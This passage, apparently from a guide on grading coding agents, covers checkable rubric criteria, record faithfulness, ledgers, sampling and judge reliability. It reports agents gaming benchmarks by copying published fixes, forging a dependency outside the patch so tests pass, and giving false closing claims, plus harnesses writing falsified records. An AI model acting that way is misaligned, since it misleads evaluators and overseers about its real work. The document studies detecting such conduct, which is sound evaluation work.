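Graders may interpret "no duplicated printing code" differently, but they can at least look at the same code. A criterion such as "the agent tested its work well" is much harder to check, because graders have to decide which part of the run to look at and what counts as testing well. A better version is "the record shows the full test suite run after the last edit, with exit code 0". (A program returns an exit code when it finishes, and 0 normally means no error.) A person who knows nothing else about the run can find the last edit, look for the test command after it and read the exit code.

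### The parts of a checkable criterion

A checkable criterion makes a claim, names the evidence that would settle it, says where to find that evidence and gives a rule for missing evidence. Here are two examples for `tally`:

| Part | Testing | Closing message |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent tested the final version of its code | What the agent says about the program's behaviour is true |
| Evidence | A run of the full test suite with exit code 0 | The message, and the output of the submitted program |
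| Where to look | The record, after the last edit to any file | The last message in the record, and the grader's own run of plain `tally` |
| If evidence is missing | "Not shown" | "Not shown" for any statement the grader can't test |

B's closing message says that existing behaviour is unaffected, but plain `tally` now prints a header row. B therefore fails the criterion on the closing message, and anyone with the patch can confirm it.

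It's safer for the testing criterion to require the summary line of the test output as well as the exit code. Agents often pipe test output into another command to shorten it, and most shells then return that command's exit code, so the record can show a 0 after failed tests.

The rule for missing evidence matters because an action missing from the record may still have happened. If the record contains no test run, the agent may have skipped the tests, or the harness may have failed to save the entry. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired edition of SWE-Bench Pro, used a program to find test results in the records of three open-weight models. The program labelled 32 of 40 sampled test outputs, all correctly, and left the other 8 undecided. Anthropic advises evaluators to let a model judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it doesn't invent a verdict.

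The evaluator also has to decide how "not shown" affects the score. Let *W* be the total weight of the rubric, *M* the weight of the criteria met and *U* the weight of those not shown. The true score *S* then lies in the range

$$\frac{M}{W}\;\le\; S\;\le\;\frac{M+U}{W}.$$

Suppose the rubric has 10 points. A meets criteria worth 6 points and has 1 point not shown, so its score is between 0.6 and 0.7. B meets 5 points and has 3 not shown, so its score is between 0.5 and 0.8. A is ahead if "not shown" counts as unmet, but B is ahead if it counts as met or if those criteria are dropped from the total (0.71 to 0.67). Dropping them rewards B for the gaps in its record. Reporting the range is the most honest option, and the bottom of the range is zero if a blocker is among the criteria not shown.

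These gaps may not affect the two systems equally. The program that Dan and colleagues used undercounts edits to test files in mini-SWE-agent runs, because that harness edits files through shell commands. A criterion about editing tests would therefore partly measure how each harness records edits.

### What counts as evidence

A criterion can also rule out some evidence. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of the bugs that coding agents find, an auditor may strike out an entry only by citing accepted kinds of evidence. The auditor can cite code and run it, but can't cite the message that came with a fix or the discussion that led to the fix. By the same rule, B's closing message is evidence only of what B claimed, not of what the program does.

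Reviewers of research software have a stricter version of this rule. Software engineering conferences award badges to the code and data behind a paper if reviewers can get them to work. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, wrote a rubric for these reviews called ArtifactGuide, which sorts evidence into four levels:

- **E0**: nothing the reviewer can execute.
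- **E1**: static files or results that the paper's authors computed in advance.
- **E2**: valid output from a representative part of the work, which the reviewer ran.
- **E3**: output from all or nearly all of the main work, which the reviewer ran.

Only E2 and E3 count towards the badge for working software, so authors can't earn it with results they produced themselves. Reviewers also record every repair they make, such as installing a missing package or correcting a path, so that the authors don't get credit for them. An agent that applies the rubric links each item in its report to command output or part of a log, so a reader who doubts a verdict can judge the evidence for themselves.

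Reviewers still disagreed at first, even with rubric items tied to evidence. When two reviewers tried a draft of the rubric on the software from 24 papers, they gave the same final badge in only 54% of cases, partly because the draft didn't say whether working software had to reproduce the whole paper or just a representative part. After settling those boundaries, they agreed on all 24, but this is weak evidence because they had already discussed the cases. They also agreed well on 60 new cases.

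### The case for naming recorded evidence

The argument for checkable criteria has three premises:

1. A sceptic who disputes a verdict should be able to repeat it.
2. A sceptic wasn't present at the run, and can repeat only a verdict that rests on stored evidence.
3. The record is a faithful account of the run.
4. So criteria should name evidence in the record.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, give reasons to examine the record of a run even when nobody disputes the verdict. Shortcuts and benchmark faults can distort a pass rate, and the rate may not predict how useful an agent will be or show that it took dangerous actions.

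One objection is that good design may leave no trace. An agent might consider adding a cache to `tally` and decide it isn't worth the trouble, without writing any of this down. Ullrich, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance*, point out that a decision isn't wrong just because the record links it to no source. A detailed record doesn't make a decision right either, because the agent's explanation may not describe how it reached the result, and its tests may rest on the same mistaken assumption as its code. The paper is a proposal based on experience in industrial projects and reports no experiment.

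The objection is weaker than it looks because the stored evidence includes the final code, where a reviewer can judge most design qualities and cite the relevant lines. Two people can still read the same lines and disagree. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) uses a stricter standard in an audit of 2,265 coding tasks, counting a suspected error only after someone reproduces it by running code. To show that a test is too strict, for example, a coding agent has to write a different fix that follows the request, and the test has to reject it. Anyone can repeat that run, which leaves less to dispute, but a model still has to judge whether the different fix is reasonable.

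A more serious danger is that the rubric ends up measuring whatever is easy to see. Suppose B ran the full test suite after its last edit and got exit code 0, while A never ran the suite and only compared the output of plain `tally` before and after. B meets the testing criterion and A doesn't, so B appears to have tested better, even though A checked the one thing that mattered and B missed it.

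Dan and colleagues found that agents that tested their work after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving a task, after accounting for the harness, the programming language and the length of the run. For a model that solves 90% of tasks, doubling the odds means solving about 95%. This is a correlation, which may arise because easy tasks are also easier to test.

ArtifactGuide suggests a way to resist the drift. The agent that applies it matched human verdicts on documentation 93% of the time, but only 78% of the time on whether other researchers could reuse the software. ArtifactGuide keeps the question about reuse despite the lower agreement, and has the reviewer try the software on a new input or in a new setting. A grader could likewise check how easy each `tally` patch is to extend by adding a `--csv` option to both and counting the places that need editing. Some qualities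 can't be tested even this way, and they should stay in the rubric as criteria that need judgement, with their points reported separately.

### Is the record faithful?

The harness that runs an agent usually also writes the record of the run. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether someone who didn't observe the run can check that record without trusting the harness.

They began by auditing sixteen agent frameworks and found none that allows this. Thirteen keep nothing that would help. The other three keep an append-only log, but the framework writes that log too. A language model reached these verdicts by reading the source code, and it quoted the file and line for each. A model from another developer agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the other. No person checked this particular finding, which is a weakness, though the quoted lines make it easy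 to check.

Sealing the record with a hash doesn't show that it is accurate, because an unchanged file can have been false from the start. When Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records for 28 runs, all 28 passed the harness's own hash checks.

They then had five harnesses run 14 short tasks twice each and gave the 140 records to three language models. The models had to name the fault the agent had worked on, quote the passages they relied on, and say which passages were corroborated, that is, based on something other than the agent's own words. They also had to say whether anyone had altered the record. Volunteers repeated parts of the exercise.

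| Reader | Named the fault | Quoted passages corroborated | Overestimate of that share | Altered records noticed | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 18 points | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 41% | 55 points | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 48% | 46 points | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | – | – | 37% | 10% |

The models named the fault in at most 17% of runs when they saw only the final code, so the records are clearly informative. But every model overrated its evidence. The evidence is even weaker than the table suggests, because command output counts as corroborated even though the harness saved it. Only 16% to 22% of the quoted passages came from outside the harness.

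The researchers used a mechanical rule to decide which passages were corroborated, and human annotators agreed with it on 82 of 100. That much disagreement makes the 18-point figure somewhat uncertain, but it can't plausibly explain gaps of 46 and 55 points. The researchers also predicted that Claude Sonnet 5 would overestimate by at least 10 points on a new set of runs, and the actual overestimate was 30 points.

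A model that grades a rubric is in the same position as these readers and may mark "the agent checked the default output" as met because the agent said so. The criterion should require the grader to quote command output. A script should then confirm that the quoted passage exists, because 4% to 15% of the passages these models quoted appeared nowhere in the material.

Records can mislead even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Its records were missing tool calls on 19 of 28 runs driven by GPT-5.5, for this reason and a similar one. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

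Such a gap could change the verdict on a criterion about what the agent tried to do, such as "the agent never attempted to delete files outside the project". That criterion would favour SWE-agent in a comparison with a harness that saves refused calls. The gap can't change the verdict on whether the test suite passed, because SWE-agent refused the missing calls instead of running them.

### A second account of the run

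Dai and colleagues propose a second account of the run, which they call a ledger. One program outside the harness logs every message between the harness and the model. Another logs every process that starts, its exit code and every file that changes. Scripts compare the ledger with the record and report anything that appears in only one of them.

In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the rules before 84 new runs. The comparison detected 64 of 66 altered records and wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean ones. It also found missing entries in 15 of the clean records, but SWE-agent had really omitted those entries. An earlier test detected 109 of 115 altered records, but its false alarms are harder to interpret because the researchers added exceptions after reading the records. The comparison flagged 37 of 115 clean records with the exceptions named in advance, and 1 with the added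 exceptions.

Exit codes were especially useful evidence. In one experiment, the harness reported failing tests as passing, both to the model and in the record. The logged exit codes revealed all 11 cases, with no false alarms on 14 honest runs. An outside log can therefore be used to check the testing criterion from the start of this section.

The ledger assumes that whoever runs the sandbox is honest, and the researchers tested it only on tasks of up to seven minutes. Scripts have to read it, because giving it to the model readers hardly changed how often they named the fault. Its core is only about 230 lines of standard code, and each record format needs another 15 to 26 lines. Evaluators who run both coding systems can easily add a ledger. If they receive finished records from a vendor instead, they can't add one and would have to rerun a sample of the tasks.

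Records are accurate often enough to be worth reading, but a harness's own record shouldn't be used to settle a dispute between its vendor and a buyer. An evaluator can check the final code without relying on the record by applying the patch to a fresh copy of the project and rerunning the tests. Dan and colleagues do this for their main results, and it caught several runs in which an agent had forged a missing dependency outside its patch, so that the tests passed in the agent's sandbox but failed in the clean one.

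### What to store

Zhong and Zhu list eight kinds of trace that a harness should save for each run, along with the patch.

| Trace | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Action | Files read and edited, tools run, and the point at which the agent declared the work complete |
| Tool | Each command, its exit code, how long it took, whether it timed out and whether the agent recovered |
| Context | Which project documents the agent consulted and what they contributed |
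| Verification | Each check, its method and result, the requirements it covers and the agent's interpretation |
| Failure attribution | Observed and expected output, the suspected cause, other explanations and the next step |
| Intervention | Any human help, and whether a better harness would have made it unnecessary |
| Entropy | Leftover files, stale documentation, weakened tests and similar burdens, each rated from 0 to 3 |
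| Outcome | The final classification and summary figures |

The tool trace and the "requirements it covers" field in the verification trace are the most useful parts of the record for a rubric. With both, a grader can trace a requirement such as "default output is unchanged" to the command that tested it. If the full test suite times out, Zhong and Zhu have the harness record the timeout so nobody can mistake the missing result for a pass.

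The list mixes observations, such as a command and its exit code, with opinions, such as the agent's interpretation of a check, the suspected cause of a failure and the severity rating. A criterion that relies on these opinions is no more checkable than one that relies on the closing message. Zhong and Zhu tried the scheme on only one small task, so it's unclear how well agents would fill in the longer entries on real work.

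For a comparison, the evaluator should also keep the registered plan, the output of their own test runs, any ledger, and the judge's verdicts with the passages it cited. Dan and colleagues are releasing all 5,778 records from their comparison of three models in three harnesses, so others can check or regrade them.

### An audit trail behind every leaderboard

A sceptic may accept that an agent failed a test but doubt that the test was fair. Ganhotra addresses this with the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". He wants every quoted score to come with disclosures, such as audit results and hidden requirements, and a statement of how much uncertainty remains. He imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around it, without learning that the benchmark's publisher has disowned the benchmark.

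Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)". It gave no results for other developers' models and no information about the tasks or how they were vetted. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, advertised scores on its own CursorBench. Nobody outside these companies can check the figures.

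He also criticises OpenAI for publishing the findings of its two benchmark audits without the labels for individual tasks. Readers know that roughly 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken, but can't check whether a particular failure came from one of them. The engineers who worked for Dan and colleagues kept much better records. For each suspected fault, they noted whether it was real, partly real or mistaken, and cited the file and line. Checking 200 flagged tasks this way took 23 engineers 404 hours, or about two hours per task. That is practical for a benchmark that companies use to sell products, but probably not for a team comparing two agents on its own code.

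Cognition keeps FrontierCode private for the usual reason, that developers can train on published tasks. This justifies withholding the tasks and the records of runs on them, but not the number of tasks that failed an audit, the checks for leaked solutions or the score on a cleaner subset.

### When the course of a run should count

A grader may be able to check something in the record that shouldn't affect the score. *AgentLens* shows how this can go wrong. It merges several passing runs of a task into a map of known routes, then scores other runs partly by how closely they follow the map and partly by how orderly they are. It sorts the 122 passing runs with the lowest scores into five groups:

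| Why the run scored badly | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated similar attempts until one worked | 42 |
| Made a partial fix that passed because the tests had gaps | 41 |
| Made a short change and never verified it | 19 |
| Took a different but valid approach | 15 |
| Explored far more than necessary | 5 |

The 15 runs with a different but valid approach lost points for being unusual. Better tests would have failed the 41 partial fixes. That leaves 66 runs, just under 6% of all passing runs, whose only fault was the way the agent worked. The groups come from automatic signals, so the split is rough.

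Ranking systems by such a score can also favour a weak one. GPT-4o passed only 34.9% of its runs, the lowest share of eight models, but came third on the quality of its passing runs. *What Resolve Rate Hides* more cautiously compares runs with each other without treating any route as ideal. An odd route doesn't make a sound patch any worse, and running more tasks shows more directly than grading the route whether such routes fail elsewhere. The evaluator can separately measure the tokens or hours a run uses.

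If an agent copies its patch from the published fix, passing is poor evidence of how it will handle new bugs, however good the patch is. Looking up an existing fix is sensible at work, but a benchmark uses old bugs to predict performance on new ones, which have no published fix yet.

The record can make such a case easy to prove. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* gives a good example.

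In one Django task, the model judge in that 2026 paper cites the numbered message where the agent read the later fix, then the message where it wrote a matching patch with the same explanatory comments. A human reviewer gave the run the same grade.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) proposes a rule for disqualifying passes that treats every pass as legitimate by default. To call one a violation, a judge needs evidence showing how the agent got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected the grade or was intended to. If a pass doesn't reflect a real solution but some of that evidence is missing, the judge calls it unearned without accusing the agent of anything.

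Applying the rule can reverse a comparison. On one set of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, Claude Fable 5 passed 49 and its successor, Fable 5.1, passed 36. Luo and colleagues found violations in 36 of Fable 5's passes and 4 of Fable 5.1's, which leaves 13 for Fable 5 and 32 for Fable 5.1. The two models may not have had the same network access, so these counts aren't a fair comparison of the models, but they show how much an outcome score can depend on copied work.

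Whether the agent acted intentionally is the hardest part of the rule to check, but a comparison of ability doesn't need to establish it. A pass obtained by copying is equally uninformative about ability whether or not the agent knew it was breaking a rule. Intent matters more when deciding how far to trust the agent to work unsupervised.

Counting every copied pass as a failure would be too harsh. Dan and colleagues found that one model had copied the published fix on 351 tasks it solved. With access to GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, so it hadn't needed the copy on about two thirds of the tasks, unless it remembered the fixes from training. The fairest remedy is to block access and run the task again. The registered plan should specify this and apply it to both systems.

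Some dangerous actions need their own criterion even when the patch is sound and original, because they don't appear in the patch. For example, an agent might delete a user's unsaved work or upload private code while looking for help. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a pass rate can conceal such actions. The criterion should name the action, and the grader should look for it in the sandbox's own log of processes, files and network requests, because a harness like SWE-agent may not save the calls it refused.

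## Sampling results and checking them by hand

Anyone who doubts a verdict can settle it by rerunning the tests or reading the record, but a comparison may produce thousands of verdicts, and most evaluators have time to review only a few dozen, or a few hundred at most. If they choose those runs well, they can estimate how often the grader is wrong, in which direction, and whether its errors favour one system. The calculation is the same whether the grader is a test suite or a model.

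### Estimating the true pass rate

Suppose a grader scored 400 runs and passed 300 of them, a pass rate of 75%. A reviewer picks 60 of the passes and 40 of the failures at random and judges each patch afresh. Of the 60 passes, 12 didn't deserve to pass (20%). Of the 40 failures, 2 did (5%). Applying these rates to all 400 runs gives

$$300\times 0.80+100\times 0.05=245$$

good patches, so the true pass rate is about 61%, not 75%. The 95% margin on that estimate is about 7 points either way. This is rough, but it is enough to reject the 75%.

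The estimate has to weight passes and failures by their share of all runs. Of the 100 patches in the sample, 50 are good (48 passes and 2 failures), but that 50% rate doesn't apply to all runs because failures make up 40% of the sample and only 25% of the runs. Nearly all of the 7-point margin of error comes from the passes, so a reviewer with time for 20 more checks should check passes.

People use "false accept rate" for two different figures. The first is the share of passes that are wrong, 20% in this example, which is what matters to someone about to merge passing patches. The second is the share of bad patches that pass, which is 39% here (60 of about 155). The second figure describes the grader itself, and an evaluator needs it to correct scores by the method described later.

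False accepts and false rejects can also offset each other. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a model judge that made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which together moved the overall rate by only 4 points. A pass rate can therefore be nearly right even when many individual verdicts are wrong, which is a problem when deciding which patches to keep.

### Choosing which runs to check

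In a simple random sample, every run has the same chance of selection. The sample needs no weights and is hard to get wrong, but it gives little information about anything rare. Jarmak illustrates this with 1,000 items, of which 950 are routine passes, 30 are borderline and 20 are clear defects. A random sample of 100 will contain about two of the defects, so a grader that accepts everything would look excellent on it, and missing one defect would change the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points.

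A stratified sample fixes how many runs come from each group. For a comparison of coding systems, three ways of grouping are useful:

| Group runs by | What the reviewer learns | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Whether the grader is more lenient with A than with B | A random 100 from ten systems includes only about ten runs of each |
| Verdict | False accepts and false rejects separately | A system that passes 90% of its runs has few failures to check |
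| Type of task | Where the grader is weak, such as user interfaces or concurrency | One easy category can dominate the sample |

Two systems, two verdicts and five types of task make 20 groups, so 100 checks split evenly would cover only five runs in each. Most evaluators would do better to fix how many runs they check for each system and verdict, and make sure that every type of task is included.

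Reviewers find faults fastest by checking runs where trouble seems likely, such as passes in which the agent edited a test file or runs on which two judges disagreed. But a sample chosen this way doesn't give a fault rate for the whole comparison. OpenAI's 59.4%, for example, described only the tasks that o3 kept failing. Jarmak adds that a reviewer who looks only at disagreements will never see the errors that two graders share.

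An evaluator can check every suspicious run and still estimate the overall error rate by counting the suspicious runs separately. Suppose a script flags 40 of 400 runs, and a reviewer checks all 40 and finds 20 wrong verdicts. The reviewer also checks 60 random runs from the other 360 and finds 3 wrong, which suggests about 18 in that group. The estimate is then 38 wrong verdicts out of 400, or 9.5%, whereas the flagged runs alone would have suggested 50%. The evaluator has to settle the script's rule before anyone looks at the results, and the reviewer has to sample the unflagged runs at random.

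### GameEngineBench as a model

*GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) describes a hand check that other evaluators could copy with a few changes. The benchmark has 110 programming tasks from nine projects built on the game engine Unreal Engine 5. Eleven pairings of model and harness each attempted every task once, producing 1,210 submissions. Hidden tests graded them, in many cases by running a whole networked game session and comparing what the server and the players' machines recorded.

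To check the grades, La and colleagues drew a random sample of 39 tasks, stratified by project and by whether the tests examine a connected player's copy of the game. For each task they took the submissions from the same five pairings, 195 in total. They used a fixed seed, the starting number for the random generator, so anyone with the code can redraw the same sample. Registering the seed in advance also prevents an evaluator from redrawing until the sample looks favourable.

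Two experts checked the submissions against the task's written specification. One reviewed 112 and the other 113, including 30 that both reviewed. They initially agreed on 27 of those 30 and settled the other three by discussion. In the end they upheld all 195 verdicts.

Using the specification as the standard was a good choice, because a reviewer who compares patches with a reference solution may reject a correct patch for being different, as a narrow test can. Sampling the same five pairings on every task also helps. If the reviewers had found errors, La and colleagues could have compared error rates across systems without worrying that one system's sample came from harder tasks.

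The sampling didn't set how many passing submissions were included, though. Across all submissions, 23.5% passed. If the sampled ones passed at the same rate, about 46 of the 195 did, so the check provides much weaker evidence about false accepts than about false rejects.

### When the reviewers find nothing wrong

Finding no errors doesn't mean there are none. If a grader is wrong on a share *e* of runs, the chance that *n* random checks all come out clean is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *e* gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

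$$e_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Clean checks | Upper 95% bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 99 | 2.98% |
| 299 | 1.00% |

When *n* checks find no problems, the 95% upper limit on the true problem rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*. With 59 clean checks, as in Ding and colleagues' study of network access, the true rate could still be almost 5%, and it takes 99 to get below 3%. A reviewer who finds no problems in 20 runs has established little, because the true rate could still be about 14%.

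For 195 clean checks the formula gives 1.5%, but it assumes that the checks are independent. La and colleagues drew tasks, not single submissions. The five submissions for a task face the same tests, so if one of those tests is faulty, several verdicts may be wrong together. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the sample to an effective size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how strongly errors on the same task go together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all or none). With *m* = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 195 submissions are worth 65 independent ones and the bound rises to 4.5%. With ρ = 1 they are worth 39, and the bound is 7.4%. These figures are slightly too cautious because the 39 tasks are a large part of the 110. The GameEngineBench grades still look very good, but the evidence supports "probably under 5% wrong" better than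 "correct".

The same care applies when a rubric produces many verdicts on one answer. Twenty verdicts on one patch are not independent, because a misreading of the patch can affect several of them. Evaluators can account for this by resampling whole patches when they calculate an interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study of peer review, resampling whole papers because comments on the same paper are related.

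Evaluators can also look for false accepts by planting faults. La and colleagues made 567 copies of their reference solutions, each with one deliberate error, and the tests rejected 550 of them (97.0%). In one of the 17 survivors, a timer that should keep adding computer-controlled opponents to the game fires only once. The test checks that the timer is active when the match starts but doesn't wait for a second wave. La and colleagues had also used these faulty copies to improve the tests, so they regard the 97% as an upper limit for new bugs. Planted faults complement a hand check because the evaluator knows that the code is wrong, though not whether agents make such errors.

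### Blinding and disputes

Reviewers find it easier to agree with a verdict they already know. A reviewer who has seen that B failed the hidden tests for `tally` will look for a reason and find the header row. If the grader had wrongly passed B, the same reviewer might read three sensible tests, run `--json` once and move on.

The reviewer should therefore not see the grader's verdict, the name of the system or the other reviewer's opinion. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the form for human labelers showed the judge's verdict. The researchers checked whether this had influenced the labels, but their check had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point shift. La and colleagues report no blinding either, which makes their record of 195 upheld verdicts somewhat less impressive.

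*SLR-Eval* (2026) used a stricter procedure. In this benchmark, an agent reads an early design proposal for a project such as Linux or Kubernetes, lists the proposal's faults and suggests revisions. The rubric comes from the project experts' reviews of the proposal. To check the model judges, two people graded 28 answers on every criterion. They received the rubric and the answer, knew the agents only by letter, and saw neither the judges' verdicts nor each other's.

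Blinding is harder with code because agents sign commit messages, mention their own names in comments and have recognisable habits. A script can remove the names but not the habits, so an evaluator might test the blinding by asking reviewers at the end to guess which system wrote each patch.

A second reviewer is worth having even if they check only part of the sample. METR's maintainers accepted 68% of patches that their projects had previously merged, so one person's rejection is weak evidence of a grading error. In GameEngineBench, the experts initially disagreed on 3 of 30 submissions because the specification was ambiguous or the behaviour was hard to interpret. With only 30 submissions, the true rate of such disputes could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. At the upper end, many verdicts would depend on how the reviewer interprets the request.

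The plan should include a way for reviewers to settle disputes. Discussion takes little effort and often reveals that one reviewer overlooked something, but the more senior or more stubborn person may win. A third reviewer who doesn't know the earlier opinions avoids that problem. Jarmak recommends storing each person's original label along with the settled label and the rubric version, since settling a label doesn't remove the ambiguity that caused the dispute. If several disputes concern one criterion, the evaluator can report the score with and without that criterion.

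Hired annotators and an internal group independently labelled all 2,458 items in RuVerBench, the benchmark from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, and the researchers then rechecked every disagreement. The work took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per item. At that rate, 100 checks would take about 20 hours.

### Agreement beyond chance

The two reviewers in SLR-Eval gave the same verdict on 89.6% of 852 criteria. To correct this figure for chance, Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two people answering at random would reach:

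$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

One reviewer marked 27.7% of the criteria as met and the other 32.3%. If they had answered at random with those frequencies, both would have said "met" on 0.277 × 0.323 of the criteria and "not met" on 0.723 × 0.677 of them:

$$p_e=0.089+0.489\approx0.579,\qquad \kappa=\frac{0.896-0.579}{1-0.579}\approx0.75.$$

The reviewers therefore achieved about three quarters of the agreement possible beyond chance. *SLR-Eval* calculates a 95% interval of 0.70 to 0.81 by resampling whole answers.

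Kappa depends heavily on how often each label occurs. In an example from Jarmak, two graders each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90, almost exactly the agreement rate in SLR-Eval. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement in this example, so kappa is only 0.44. If both graders pass everything, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. An evaluator should report raw agreement and label frequencies along with kappa, and avoid comparing kappas from samples with very different pass rates.

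### When the judge is kinder to one system

Errors that affect both systems equally leave their order intact, but a judge can be more lenient with one system than with another. Let θ be the share of a system's work that is really good, *a* the share of good work that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of bad work that it accepts. The observed pass rate *p* combines the correct and the wrong accepts:

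$$p=a\theta+f(1-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{p-f}{a-f}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. It also estimates how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Suppose A and B both score 60%. The judge accepts 90% of the good work from each, but it accepts 20% of A's bad work and 30% of B's, perhaps because B writes more convincing explanations. The corrected rates are

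$$\theta_A=\frac{0.60-0.20}{0.90-0.20}\approx57\%,\qquad \theta_B=\frac{0.60-0.30}{0.90-0.30}=50\%.$$

The apparent tie conceals a 7-point lead for A.

GameEngineBench contains an example of unequal errors. La and colleagues calculated that leaving out the tests that run a full game session would have raised every system's pass rate, by amounts ranging from 12.7 to 20.9 points. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting would have gained the most and moved from fourth place to second.

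Good estimates of *a* and *f*, which the correction needs, require many hand-labelled patches. If the 20% and 30% came from 40 bad patches per system (8 and 12 wrong accepts), the difference between them could easily be due to chance. A 10-point difference would exceed the 95% margin of error only with about 140 bad patches per system. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that the interval around a corrected score should include the uncertainty from both the human-labelled sample and the test runs, and criticizes most evaluations for giving no interval.

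The correction is less reliable when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that it becomes unstable when the denominator, *a* − *f*, is small. With *a* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, an error of 1 point in the observed pass rate becomes 1.4 points after correction. With *a* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.4, it becomes 5 points. The correction can also produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one dataset had only three labelled examples of the rarer class, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

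Many evaluators measure a judge's errors once and apply the same correction to every system. This takes less work, but it assumes that the judge treats all systems alike, which is in doubt. The 400-run example at the start of this section avoids this assumption if the reviewer samples passes and failures from each system separately.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes a method that starts from the human verdicts. In its simplest form, if people pass 58% of a random sample, and the judge passes 72% of that sample and 75% of all the runs, the estimate is 58 + (75 − 72) = 61%. The judge's verdicts on the remaining runs only correct for chance differences between the sample and the full set of runs. This method too requires a separate human-labelled sample for each system.

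### How reliable judges are on single criteria

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) grades agents on answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). The researchers compared three model judges with people on 200 criteria. Agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, and they chose Opus 4.5 for the benchmark. If roughly half the criteria were met, the difference between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 amounts to only about four verdicts. The graded work also came from these two models, so each judged some of its own answers.

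RuVerBench has a larger set of coding cases. Its 843 items each contain a criterion and the full record of a run, which averages 49,400 tokens. Judges are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on met criteria and their accuracy on unmet ones, so a judge that marks everything as met scores 50.

| Type of criterion | Human reference | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-27B |
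|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 90.5 | 89.4 | 86.5 | 85.0 | 83.0 | 74.0 |
| Requested outcome | – | 86.4 | 84.7 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Planning | – | 92.6 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 83.3 |
| Tool use | – | 89.7 | 90.3 | 81.8 | 72.1 | 64.7 |
| Project rules | – | 88.9 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 86.0 | 70.2 |

The best judge, like a person, is wrong on roughly one criterion in ten. At that rate, a faultless patch would pass all ten of a rubric's independently graded blockers only about a third of the time. RuVerBench leaves out the roughly 6% of criteria that its makers considered ambiguous or impossible to verify, so a rubric that nobody has cleaned up would probably give worse results.

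Judges tend to accept partial evidence as complete or add requirements that the criterion doesn't contain. In one case, a system prompt told an assistant not to reveal secret keys or mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused but cited the rule. The criterion was that the assistant shouldn't quote or paraphrase its system prompt, and the judge marked it as met because the assistant had kept the key secret.

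On the coding items, GPT-5.4 tended to be strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On average, any two of these judges shared only about a fifth of their errors. Changing the judge halfway through a comparison would therefore change which patches fail, even if the new judge were equally accurate overall.

A judge's performance also depends on its prompt. Every tested model graded coding records less accurately when it had four or five criteria in one call, and accuracy often fell by more than 10 points. Telling the judge to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Grading fewer runs is probably a safer way to save money than putting more criteria in each call.

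SLR-Eval tested the newer models GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as judges. A single verdict from one of them matched a human reviewer's 89.9% of the time (kappa 0.74), almost exactly as often as the reviewers matched each other. A panel of three verdicts from each model matched the reviewers on 95.8% of the 763 criteria on which the two reviewers agreed.

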